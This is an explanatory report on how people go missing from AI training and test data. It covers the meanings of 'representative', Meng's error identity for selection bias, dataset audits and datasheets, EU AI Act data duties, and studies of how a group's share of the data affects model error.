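# Representative and inclusive datasets for AI: the problem of who gets counted

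## Who is counted, and what makes a dataset representative

Most AI systems now in use are models that developers train to find patterns in records of past cases, such as photographs of skin, recordings of speech or hospital files. A model tends to work best on people who resemble those in the records. If some of the people it will affect are missing, rare or wrongly described in the records, the developers may never find out how it affects them. The usual remedy is to ask for "representative" data, though statisticians have argued since the 1890s about what that word means.

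*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) explains in section 3.1, "Who is Counted?", how people go missing from the data behind AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards and ways of measuring, published it in March 2022 as Special Publication 1270. Four of its six authors worked at NIST and two at BNH.AI, a law firm. Its guidance is voluntary and draws on published research, conversations with experts, a workshop and public comments. The team took no measurements of their own, so estimates of how large each problem is have to come from other studies.

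The target population is everyone an organisation will use a system on, and anyone else the system will affect. A group is a part of that population that shares a trait, such as age, sex, skin type, language or region. Its group share is the fraction of a dataset or population that belongs to it. A convenience dataset is one that developers use because it was easy to get, rather than because it was chosen to match a target population. The test set is the data that developers keep out of training and use to measure how well the model works.

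### How people go missing

Schwartz and colleagues describe how the need for large amounts of data leads AI developers to "go where the data is" and then fit their questions to what they find, using data because it is available rather than suitable. This often involves a proxy, a recorded feature that stands in for something else, as postcode can stand in for race or medical cost for medical need. It can also introduce label bias, where recorded answers are systematically wrong for one group, as when that group's illnesses go undiagnosed.

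Much of the data that is easiest to get is online. An internet questionnaire or a collection of social network posts describes only the users of one platform. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) cites a 2011 comparison by Alan Mislove and colleagues, which found that Twitter's users differed from the US population in geography, gender and race. Even within a platform, the most active users leave the most records.

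People often reuse datasets far from the place and time that produced them. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) discusses the Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset, medical data from a Native American community in Arizona. Programmers have used it thousands of times to practice classification. The historian Joanna Radin, who traced the dataset's history, was more interested in the people whose data it contains. Taking part in the research had not significantly reduced diabetes or obesity among them.

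In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues measured such reuse with Papers With Code, a largely volunteer-built catalogue that linked machine-learning papers to the datasets they used. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 uses in their sample, which ran to June 2021. Use was also becoming more concentrated within research areas. The median area's Gini coefficient, which is 0 when papers use all datasets equally and 1 when they all use the same one, had risen to 0.60 by 2020. Researchers also often used datasets made for other tasks. This borrowing made up at least 71.9% of dataset use in more than half of the computer-vision areas, though the median in language processing was only 27.4%. Koch and colleagues did not check who appears in the popular datasets, so their figures do not show that those datasets leave people out,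 but they do imply that a gap in one popular dataset affects a very large number of papers.

*Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026), a more recent review of 204 papers that analyse data about students' learning, has a similar result for a single field. Of the 172 open datasets in the review, 116 came from an earlier publication and the other 56 were new. The two studies measure different things, so together they do not show a trend.

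The last mechanism NIST describes begins after a system is released. People use a system less when it serves them badly, so they contribute less data to the next version, which then serves them even worse. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of voice assistants, which non-native English speakers are less likely to use. If the company retrains on its customers' recordings, the accents the assistant handled badly become even rarer in the training data. This loop is plausible, but Schwartz and colleagues argue for it by example and do not estimate how strong it is.

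They name indigenous populations, women and disabled people among the disadvantaged groups that are consistently underrepresented. Genetics is a useful case for seeing how large the gap can be, because researchers keep a public catalogue of who takes part. In *Towards Enhancing Data Equity in Public Health Data Science*, Wang, Boyd and colleagues (2025) examined the catalogue of genome-wide association studies, which search for links between genes and disease. By April 2025, people of European ancestry made up 87.0% of participants and about 9.0% of the world's population. People of African ancestry made up 1.1% of participants and 15.5% of the population, and the group that includes South Asians made up 0.4% and 33.8%. Many people took part in several studies, so these are shares of participations more than of individuals. The gap had not closed after two decades of growth in the data; earlier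 counts that Wang and colleagues cite put the European share at 81% in 2016 and 86% in 2021.

Schwartz and colleagues warn that a representative dataset can still carry the effects of past discrimination, because it accurately records a world in which some people got less. Deleting race or sex from the records doesn't help much, since a model can often infer them from a postcode or a browsing history.

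### Three meanings of "representative"

In 1979 and 1980 the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published four papers on the phrase "representative sampling". They found six uses of it: mere praise for the data, the absence of selective forces, a miniature of the population, a typical or ideal case, coverage of the population's variety, and a loose label for a sampling method that the writer goes on to specify. Three of these meanings are useful for building or judging a dataset.

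The oldest meaning of "representative" in statistical practice is that each person had a known chance of being selected for the sample. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace it to Anders Kiaer, the head of Norway's statistical office, who proposed representative sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895. Some colleagues thought the idea dangerous. Early supporters wanted every person to have nearly the same chance of selection. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman applied the word to the sampling method instead of the sample. On the view that grew out of his work, the chances can be unequal as long as the statistician knows them, because each record can then be weighted to correct for the difference, so a person with half the usual chance of selection counts double. A sample can therefore look quite unlike the population and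 still come from a representative method. This meaning descends from the one Kruskal and Mosteller call "absence of selective forces".

The second meaning, taken from Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard's list, is coverage, which requires every relevant group to appear in the data in sufficient numbers, whatever its share of the population. They liken it to Noah's Ark and found that AI researchers most often have this meaning in mind. Of 108 papers that introduced new datasets at a leading machine-learning conference in 2021, 61.1% described their data in terms of coverage, 13.9% described it as a miniature of some population, and 9.3% called it representative without giving a reason.

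The third meaning, fitness for a stated purpose, goes back to Kruskal and Mosteller's third paper, which Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite for the point that a small, lopsided dataset can be good enough for some questions. Suppose a company says its transcription software works for every speaker of English. Twenty recordings of Glaswegians that the software garbles would refute the claim, however they were chosen, but they would not help estimate how often the software fails in Britain. So anyone who calls a dataset representative has to say of whom, in what respect and for what use. One place to say this is a datasheet, a structured document about how a dataset was made and what it should be used for. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) also warns that a sample may be representative on one trait and not on another.

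These meanings can conflict even in a simple case. Suppose 90% of a population belongs to group A and 10% to group B, and the budget covers 1,000 records. A random draw that gives everyone an equal chance yields about 900 records from A and 100 from B. A design for comparing the two groups may instead take 500 from each. The table shows each design's 95% margin of error for a trait that about half of each group has.

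| What the developer wants to estimate | 900 from A, 100 from B | 500 from A, 500 from B |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in group A | ±3.3 points | ±4.4 points |
| Rate in group B | ±9.8 points | ±4.4 points |
| Difference between the groups | ±10.3 points | ±6.2 points |
| Rate in the whole population | ±3.1 points | ±4.0 points, after weighting |

The proportional draw gives better estimates for the population as a whole but much worse ones for group B. The equal design needs weighting to estimate rates for the whole population. If 20% of group A and 40% of group B have an illness, the true rate in the population is 22%, but the unweighted average of the 1,000 records is 30%. Both designs select people with known probabilities, so both are representative in Neyman's sense. If the 500 people from each group had been volunteers, the data would still cover both groups, but no weighting could reliably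 make it representative of the population.

Coverage also gets harder with every trait a developer adds. Dividing the 100 records from group B by sex and five age bands leaves about ten people in each cell. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard describe the same difficulty in ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers who tried to balance its demographics could balance only one trait at a time, because combinations such as race and gender left too few pictures.

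A dataset that matches the proportions of its source population does not guarantee that models trained on it will perform equally well for every group. HAM10000, a widely used collection of skin lesion images from Austria and Australia, has about 20 images of lighter skin for every image of darker skin. In *Predictive Representativity*, Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025) say this ratio may well reflect the patients the images came from. They trained five standard image models on HAM10000 and tested them on 167 images from a separate collection in Bogotá. All five were worse at detecting malignant lesions on darker skin. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were so few test images, and the study cannot show that the number of training images caused it.

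### Why size does not cure selection

It is tempting to think that enough data will make up for a poor selection. The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how far it can. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, starts from the gap between the average in a dataset and the average in the whole population, and proves that this gap always equals the product of three numbers:

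error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the dataset, and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity of interest, which measures how much people differ on it. The term ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between being recorded and having a high value. If people with high values are more likely to be in the dataset, ρ is positive and the dataset's average is too high.

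To prove this, let R equal 1 for each person in the dataset and 0 for everyone else in the population. The dataset average minus the population average is the covariance of R with the quantity being averaged, divided by f, the fraction of the population in the dataset. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f gives √((1 − f)/f). The proof assumes nothing about how the data came about, except that the recorded values are true.

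Suppose a dataset holds 1 million records from a population of 10 million, exactly half of whom have some trait. The fraction recorded, f, is 0.1, so √((1 − f)/f) is 3, and the trait's standard deviation, σ, is 0.5. Suppose also that the correlation between having the trait and being recorded, ρ, is 0.05, which sounds negligible. The error is then 0.05 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.075, so 57.5% of the records show the trait, when the true share is 50%. This happens if just 11.5% of the people with the trait enter the dataset, compared with 8.5% of those without it. Treating the records as a random sample would give a margin of error of only about 0.1 percentage points.

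The effective sample size expresses this damage as the size of the random sample that would give an equally accurate estimate. It is roughly f/(1 − f) divided by ρ², which here is about 44. If ρ stayed the same, recording 5 million people, half the population, would raise the effective sample size only to 400, and a million records from a population of 100 million would give one of about 4, because it depends on the fraction of the population recorded, not the number of records.

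Random sampling avoids this by making ρ tiny, typically about one divided by the square root of the population size, or 0.0003 for 10 million people. Meng compares it to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the cook has stirred well. In survey data on the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated ρ at about −0.005 for people's reports that they would vote for Donald Trump. Even with a correlation that small, 2.3 million responses, or 1% of eligible voters, are only about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

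The identity applies to averages, and Meng leaves predictions about individuals, which many AI systems make, to later work. It therefore doesn't show how much a skewed training set harms a model. But it does apply directly to a model's accuracy on a test set, which is an average of right and wrong answers. If the people on whom a model fails are less likely to be in the test set, its measured accuracy will be too high, and a larger test set of the same kind will mostly make the developers more confident in the wrong figure.

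Surveys of vaccination in the United States could be tested unusually cleanly because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) kept a count to check them against. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (*Nature*), Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) examined estimates of how many adults had received a first dose against COVID-19 between 9 January and 19 May 2021. One survey, which the Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University ran with Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week. Another, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse, collected about 75,000 in each round. They found that by May the Delphi-Facebook survey overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points and the Census survey by 14. A Harvard news report on the paper (2021) put the Delphi-Facebook estimate at 70% and the CDC's count at 53%.

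An error of 17 points is about what one would expect from a random sample of fewer than ten people. Under Meng's identity, a correlation of roughly 0.01 between answering the survey and being vaccinated is enough to produce this error in a country with some 250 million adults. Axios and Ipsos ran a third survey with only about 1,000 responses a week, but they recruited its panel more carefully, and its estimates stayed close to the CDC's. The CDC's count was also imperfect, but when Bradley and colleagues allowed for a 5% error in it, they still found the Delphi-Facebook figure 14 to 20 points too high.

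The Delphi-Facebook survey reached only Facebook users, and its weights corrected for age and gender but not for education or race. These limits cannot fully explain the errors, because the Census Bureau weighted its survey for education and race and was still off by 14 points. The people who answered the Census Bureau's survey probably differed from those who did not in ways the weights did not capture.

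## Judging whether an available dataset fits the people affected

To check an available dataset, the developer names the target population, chooses the groups that matter, finds reference figures for them, compares the dataset with those figures, and reads what its makers wrote about it. This order helps because people who open the data first tend to check only the groups it records.

Suppose a city wants software to transcribe calls to its emergency line, and a bank offers it 100,000 recordings of customers phoning in English. The target population includes residents, commuters, tourists, and people too ill to phone, whose treatment depends on someone else's call. The bank's recordings leave out anyone without an account, and few contain people shouting over noise such as a fire alarm. As Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard advise, the city should write down the population, the purpose and what it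 means by "representative" before it listens to the recordings.

### Choosing the groups

The groups most worth checking are those for whom the system might plausibly work differently or mistakes would do more harm. For transcription, these include people with different accents, children, and people whose speech has been affected by a stroke. Discrimination law adds others, such as racial groups, whether or not anyone expects the system to work differently for them.

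Racial categories are hard to apply across countries. Brazil's census asks about "colour or race" and offers five answers, including *parda* (brown or mixed), which has no counterpart on the US form. France's census does not ask about race at all. A developer therefore can't compare a dataset with American racial labels to Brazilian population figures without relabelling it, which may mean contacting the people in it again. Tests for bias in language models have a similar limit. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* that most of these tests are only in English, and their own list of the traits such tests cover comes largely from a US employment agency.

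Skin type does not depend on a national census, but it is a poor stand-in for race. Dermatologists often use the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types by how it burns and tans. People who call themselves Black span several of these types, and someone from southern India may have the same type as someone from Nigeria, so a dataset could cover all six types and contain hardly anyone of African descent. Skin colour may well be the trait that matters for software that works from photographs, but skin type does not help in checking a system that does not use images of people, such as one that ranks job applications.

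Combinations of traits need to be checked separately. If half the people in a dataset are women and half have darker skin, it looks balanced on both traits, yet every woman in it could have lighter skin and every man darker skin. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) cites a well-known test of three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men and wrong on up to about a third of darker-skinned women. Averages for women, or for people with darker skin, would have understated the error rate for darker-skinned women. Developers can't check every combination, so it makes sense to choose a few in advance, based on past failures.

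### Comparing the dataset with the population

A reference figure should describe the target population, but the obvious source often describes a slightly different one. A census records which languages the city's residents speak at home, but not how they sound in English or how often they call for an ambulance. For a medical tool, people with the disease are usually a better reference than the whole country, though figures for diagnosed patients miss anyone doctors failed to diagnose.

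Whether a dataset underrepresents a group can depend on which population figure it is compared with. Zhang and colleagues say that BBQ, a set of questions for detecting stereotypes in language models, underrepresents Indigenous people, who account for under 2% of it compared with about 5% in US census estimates. But the 2020 census counted 1.1% of the population as American Indian or Alaska Native alone, and 2.9% when people who also gave another race are included. BBQ's share is far below 5% and somewhat below 2.9%, but it may not be below 1.1%.

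Once the figures are in place, the simplest comparison is to divide each group's share of the dataset by its share of the population. A result of 1 means that the two match. Suppose the city sorts callers by first language and gets these invented figures:

| First language | Share of population | Share of dataset | Dataset share ÷ population share |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60% | 80% | 1.33 |
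| Spanish | 25% | 15% | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 10% | 4% | 0.4 |
| Vietnamese | 5% | 1% | 0.2 |

Vietnamese speakers appear in the dataset at a fifth of their rate in the population. An evaluator also needs the number of recordings, because a 1% share is 1,000 recordings in a dataset of 100,000 but only ten in a dataset of 1,000. Counting people is better than counting recordings, since a thousand calls from 40 customers give a much narrower picture of an accent than a thousand calls from a thousand customers.

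Researchers often want a single number for the whole comparison. Zhang and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the dataset and the population match and grows as they move apart:

divergence = Σ d × ln(d/p)

Here d is a group's share of the dataset, p is its share of the population, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means the sum over all groups. For the city's figures, the four terms are 0.230, −0.077, −0.037 and −0.016, which add up to about 0.10.

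Suppose the bank deletes every Vietnamese speaker, so the shares become 81%, 15%, 4% and 0%. The divergence rises only to about 0.13. The formula weights each group by its share of the dataset, so a group missing from the dataset adds nothing to the sum. The score rises only because the Vietnamese speakers' small negative term, −0.016, drops out and the English speakers' term grows from 0.230 to 0.243. Swapping d and p fixes this, giving about 0.13 for the original dataset and infinity for the one without Vietnamese speakers. But a single score still can't show which group is underrepresented, so anyone who reports one should print the table of ratios beside it.

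### What audits of existing datasets have found

A high divergence score isn't always a fault either. Zhang and colleagues kept 16 of 137 candidate datasets according to their method section, or 24 according to their abstract. One is WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences for testing whether a model assumes that nurses are women and mechanics are men. Its divergence from US employment figures is 0.16, higher than that of the bank's recordings after the deletion. But its makers caused the mismatch on purpose by giving each of 40 occupations exactly 2.5% of the sentences, so that common jobs would not outnumber rare ones. WinoBias is therefore a reasonable tool for comparing occupations but a bad one for estimating how often a model will make mistakes about the real workforce. The two scores are also based on different numbers of categories, which is another reason not to apply a fixed pass mark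 to every dataset.

The largest audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), examined who makes public training data by tracing 3,916 datasets released between 1990 and 2024 to their original sources by hand. Organisations in Africa and South America had created less than 0.2% of the material in each medium. North American and European organisations had created 93% of the text, 61% of the hours of speech and 60% of the hours of video. The number of countries and languages represented rose every year, but most of the new ones contributed little data. The Gini coefficient, the measure of concentration that Koch and colleagues used for dataset reuse, was 0.92 across creators' countries for text, 0.86 for speech and 0.74 for video, and had not improved significantly since 2013. The pattern for languages was much the same, except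 that text became more evenly spread across language families.

These figures show where the organisations have their headquarters, which may be far from the people in the data. For instance, Asian organisations account for 39% of the speech hours, mostly because of one very large collection of YouTube audio. The Gini coefficient is also 0 only when every country has an equal share, so a collection that matched the world's population perfectly would still score well above 0, because some countries are much larger than others. Longpre and colleagues could examine only public datasets, while companies may hold private ones that fill some of the gaps. Their audit is good evidence that control over public training data has stayed concentrated, but weaker evidence about who appears in that data. The count of participants in genome studies is a better model for that question because it classified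 the participants themselves.

None of these comparisons would reveal label bias. Zhang and colleagues describe a widely used collection of tweets in which paid annotators marked posts in African-American English as offensive nearly twice as often as posts with the same meaning in standard American English. Adding more tweets by Black Americans would correct their share of the collection, but it would also add more wrong labels if the same annotators labelled them.

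### When nobody recorded the groups

Developers often cannot compare a dataset with the people affected because it does not record who belongs to which group. Even language, one of the easier traits to record, is frequently missing. The 2026 paper *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* examined 554,300 datasets on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, and found language tags on only 10.2% of them. Some of the untagged datasets contain no language, and others may name it in their descriptions, but a developer who searches by language tag will not find either kind.

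Whether a dataset's documentation discusses representation depends largely on how the data was collected. In *TEDI*, Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025) read the documentation of 114 datasets that contain human voices. A single relevant remark was enough to count as discussing representation. More than half of the datasets made by recording people directly met that test, as did just under half of those gathered from volunteers or paid workers online. The documentation of datasets copied in bulk from websites said almost nothing about representation. Bulk copying also produced most of the datasets with more than 1,000 hours of material, so the largest datasets tend to be ones whose makers never asked the speakers about themselves.

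A developer can try to fill the gap by guessing from names, postcodes, faces or voices, but the errors do most damage to small groups. Suppose 1,000 of the bank's 100,000 recordings are of Vietnamese speakers, and a program that listens for them catches 90% of them but wrongly picks 5% of everyone else. It labels 900 Vietnamese speakers correctly, along with 4,950 other people. The dataset now appears to be 5.85% Vietnamese speakers, slightly above their share of the city's population, when the true figure is 1%. About 85% of the people labelled as Vietnamese speakers are not, so any test of how well the transcription software serves the group would mostly measure how well it serves others.

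A developer who knows the program's error rates on these recordings can work backwards to the true 1%. Error rates measured on other recordings may not apply. It is usually safer to draw a random sample of the people in the dataset and ask them. With 1,000 answers, the margin of error for a true share of 1% is about 0.6 percentage points, small enough to distinguish it easily from 5%, provided that the people who reply resemble those who don't. For data copied from the web, there may be nobody to ask. The accurate entry in the table is then "unknown", and a developer who needs to know about that group will have to collect new data.

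### What EU law requires

Part of this check will become a legal duty in the European Union. The EU's AI Act places its heaviest obligations on "high-risk" systems. These include many systems used in hiring and lending, and some built into regulated products such as medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, which carries the text as amended in July 2026, the data used to train and test these systems must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose. Where applicable, it must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups of people the system is meant to be used on. The data must take account of the place and setting where the system will be used, as far as the purpose requires. Providers must also identify any gaps in the data that would prevent compliance and decide how to address them.

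Article 10 ties "sufficiently" representative to the system's intended purpose, which is close to fitness for a stated use, and sets no ratio or minimum count. A provider can meet the standard with several datasets together. If the city's software counted as high-risk, its provider could keep the bank's collection and add recordings of Vietnamese speakers.

The duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) starts them on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because of the product they are part of. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

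The same regulation changed the rules on recording group membership. EU privacy law forbids organisations to process certain sensitive data, including ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. This makes it hard to check a dataset for racial balance or the inclusion of disabled people, though age and sex are not on the list. The original AI Act contained an exception for providers of high-risk systems that needed sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a keeps this exception and extends it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. It permits these added groups to process sensitive data for this purpose but explicitly does not oblige them to look for bias.

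Article 4a allows the processing only where it is strictly necessary, and it attaches six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict controls that the organisation documents.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
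- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

According to the National Law Review, the EU's two data protection bodies had called for limits of this kind in a joint opinion of January 2026, when the extension was still a proposal. They said such processing should remain strictly necessary, with a clearly drawn scope and robust safeguards. The final text uses "strictly necessary" for both the old permission and the new one. Read literally, however, the ban on access by other parties makes it difficult to hand the labelled data to an outside auditor, and the duty to delete means that a company repeating its check two years later may have to collect the labels again. The article already applies, so providers can use it to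 prepare for 2027, but they still have to obtain the sensitive data it permits them to use.

### Reading the documentation

The last step is to read the makers' documentation, which can show how people came to be in the dataset even when the records do not. Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, modeled on the sheets that come with electronic components. They ask makers whether the dataset is a sample of a larger set and, if so, what that set is. Makers should also say whether the sample is representative and how that was verified, or why it is not representative. They should give the sampling method and the dates of collection. For data about people, they should say which subpopulations the dataset identifies, how they identified them and how large each one is. They should also say whether people reported their own details or someone inferred them, and that answer would have warned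 a buyer about the program that found too many Vietnamese speakers.

Makers answer these questions much less often than they describe the dataset's technical side. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025; first released in 2023) checked the download pages of the 25 most popular datasets on each of four public repositories. Of the 100 datasets, 95 had a description of earlier uses, but only 39 had any account of how their makers sampled, cleaned or labelled the data. The study counted these steps as one item, so fewer than 39 may have explained the sampling. Only 19 gave the dates of collection. Of the datasets about people, 15% had information on whether individuals or subpopulations could be identified. Some of the missing details may be in the research papers that introduced the datasets, but a programmer who goes straight to the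 download page won't see them.

Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) got a more favourable result by counting filled sections, whereas Rondina and colleagues looked for particular facts. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou studied 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face in March 2023. They found that 86.0% of those for the 100 most downloaded datasets had something in all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of those for datasets with no downloads. Even in the top 100, the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up only 2.1% of the text. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in a newer collection, which covers technical details well but privacy, legal matters and limitations thinly.

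A maker can also answer every question in a datasheet without telling the buyer how well each group is represented. The makers of the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models, wrote a full datasheet for it. On subpopulations, *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) has "We do not know the extent" for sources such as the Stack Exchange forums and US patents. For several collections of books, it notes only that many books identify subpopulations in various ways. The admission is useful because a buyer then knows not to assume balance, but the datasheet gives no shares to put in a table.

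The US standards agency, NIST, is drafting a common format for public documentation of AI. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) is the first public draft, published in July 2026 and numbered AI 300-1. NIST took comments until 16 September and plans to submit a final version to the bodies that write international standards. Use of the format would be voluntary. The draft's default profile for datasets, a detailed list of what to include, covers less about people than Gebru and colleagues ask for. The sampling procedure is optional, and there is no separate field for the populations that the data describes. The draft only recommends that makers mention known gaps in coverage that users might miss.

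The draft is stricter than Gebru and colleagues about suitability. If a dataset has a defined intended task, the default profile requires its makers to explain how they assessed its suitability, including whether the distribution of the data is adequate. Gebru and colleagues did not intend their questions as a checklist and left makers to adapt them. However, the draft does not specify which distribution it means, so a maker might report the balance of topics or labels without mentioning people. A maker can also claim conformity with the draft's shorter base template, in which the evaluation section is optional. The draft lets anyone write a stricter profile for a particular field, which buyers who care about representation could use. A group of hospitals, for example, could require every supplier to provide the sampling procedure and a table of patients by age, sex and ethnic group.

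Such a table would still be the supplier's own account. Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains, so a buyer with access to the records should recount at least a sample of them. With good documentation, the city might have learned at the outset that only 1% of the bank's callers were Vietnamese speakers, and not bought the recordings just because there were so many. But it would still have lacked the calls it needed from Vietnamese speakers.

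## Deciding how much training data to collect from each group

The city could pay Vietnamese speakers to record calls until they make up 5% of its training data, the same as their share of the population. People who propose plans like this usually assume that the more data a model has from a group, the better it works for that group. In some experiments, adding data from a group removed almost three quarters of a model's errors, but in others the researchers removed all of a group's data and saw little change.

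### How a group's error falls with more data

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, describe a group's error as a sum of three parts:

group error ≈ σ²/n_g^p + τ²/n^q + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group, and n is the number from everyone. The term with n_g shrinks only when the developer adds data from the group, while the term with n shrinks when the developer adds data from anyone. δ is a floor that more data of the same kind cannot lower, perhaps because some recordings are too noisy to make out. The exponents p and q set how quickly each term shrinks. Researchers estimate p, q and the remaining constants by training models on datasets of different sizes and mixes.

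Suppose, using invented numbers, that the transcription software gets 20% of words wrong for Vietnamese speakers, who account for 1,000 of its 100,000 recordings, and that p and q are both 0.5. The city then collects 3,000 more recordings of Vietnamese speakers. Quadrupling their recordings halves the part with n_g and barely changes the part with n. If the part with n_g made up 16 of the 20 percentage points, the error falls to about 12%. If it made up only 2, because the model learns most of what it needs from other callers, the error falls only to about 19%.

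Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets and found a similar contrast. In a task that involved deciding whether a picture showed something that moves by air or by land, p was 0.47 for animals, so four times as many animal pictures would cut the n_g term by about 48%. In a task that predicted income from US census records, p was 0.018 for women, so the same increase would cut the term by about 2.5%. Rolf and colleagues warn that quite different constants can fit the same results, so these figures are only a rough guide.

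The formula also implies that training data should not always match the population. Take the earlier population of 90% group A and 10% group B, and suppose that the constants are the same for both groups and p is 0.5. A developer who wants the lowest average error across the whole population should move records from A to B until moving another would no longer lower that average. At that point, A has 9^(1/(1 + p)), or about 4.3, times as many records as B, which gives B about 19% of the data. B gets almost double its population share even though the developer cares only about the average, because an extra record reduces a group's error more when the group has few records.

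In their experiments, however, the average error barely changed over a wide range of mixes when the total amount of data was held fixed. It rose sharply only near the extremes, for example when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the pictures. Each group's own error could vary much more. A developer can therefore often shift data towards a small group with little loss of accuracy for everyone else.

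One of their results contradicts the formula's assumption that extra data never hurts. They trained a model on skin images from several medical studies. One study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 showed benign lesions. Leaving that study out made the model better at telling malignant from benign lesions in the other studies. The chance that it ranked a malignant lesion above a benign one rose from 0.890 to 0.905.

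### Evidence that group share can matter little

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed 0%, 20%, 80% or 100% of a disadvantaged group from the training data in seven datasets, then tested the models on unaltered data. They measured the gap between groups in true positive rate, the share of real positive cases that a model finds. If a model finds 60% of high-earning men and 52% of high-earning women, the gap is 0.08. In separate runs, they kept the whole group but changed 20% of its positive labels to negative.

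| Prediction (disadvantaged group) | Nothing changed | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of positive labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income (women) | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| High income (unmarried people) | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| No reoffending (Black defendants) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Low local crime rate (non-white) | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
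| Employment (non-white people) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Good credit (people aged 25 or under) | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Disease on chest X-ray (women) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Skin condition (darker skin) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

The gap mostly held steady as the group shrank. In the Adult income data, it widened for women only when all of them were removed, and flipping 20% of their positive labels widened it just as much. Cutting the number of women by 80% still left about 2,000, so this result fits Rolf and colleagues' finding that problems start near the extremes. Some datasets were too noisy to show a modest effect. In the credit data, the standard deviation of the gap across repeated runs was 0.13, nearly twice the gap itself.

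Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that when a group's labels are even mildly biased, leaving the group out of training may serve it better. With 20% of the labels flipped, leaving the group out narrowed the gap in six of the eight comparisons, but the change was larger than one standard deviation only for unmarried people in the income data. These results are weak evidence for excluding anyone, and Ceccon and colleagues urge developers not to treat them as a reason to neglect inclusion.

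In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fixed the total amount of data and varied a group's share in 11 steps from 0% to 100%. They repeated this for many traits in chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. Depending on the trait, accuracy rose by between 0 and about 14 percentage points as the group's share went from 0% to 100%. Models did equally well on older patients' X-rays whether or not this round of training included older patients, but they did worse on skin images from a source that the training left out.

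They link the difference to the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers a neural network computes from each input before it gives an answer. If older and younger patients with the same diagnosis get similar numbers, what the network learns from one age group carries over to the other. If the numbers are very different, it has to learn about each group separately. They show this with a network that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even. Leaving out the red digits did little harm because colour is irrelevant to the task, but leaving out the low digits did a lot of harm because learning that 7 is odd doesn't help the network classify 3.

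They also prove a limit on how much the mix of groups in the training data can affect each group's accuracy. It applies when developers keep the representations fixed and retrain only the final step from representation to answer. Changing the mix can then change a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy, where ε is the distance between two groups' representations among cases with the same correct answer, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. The mix therefore matters little if ε is small and overall accuracy holds steady, though a large ε doesn't guarantee a large effect.

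In their main experiments, the starting model had already been trained on data from both groups, so a share of 0% meant only that a group was left out of the further training. When they trained networks from scratch or retrained every layer, the effect of group share was up to ten times as strong on one measure of error. A developer who starts from an existing model should therefore expect smaller benefits from balancing the groups than one who builds a new model.

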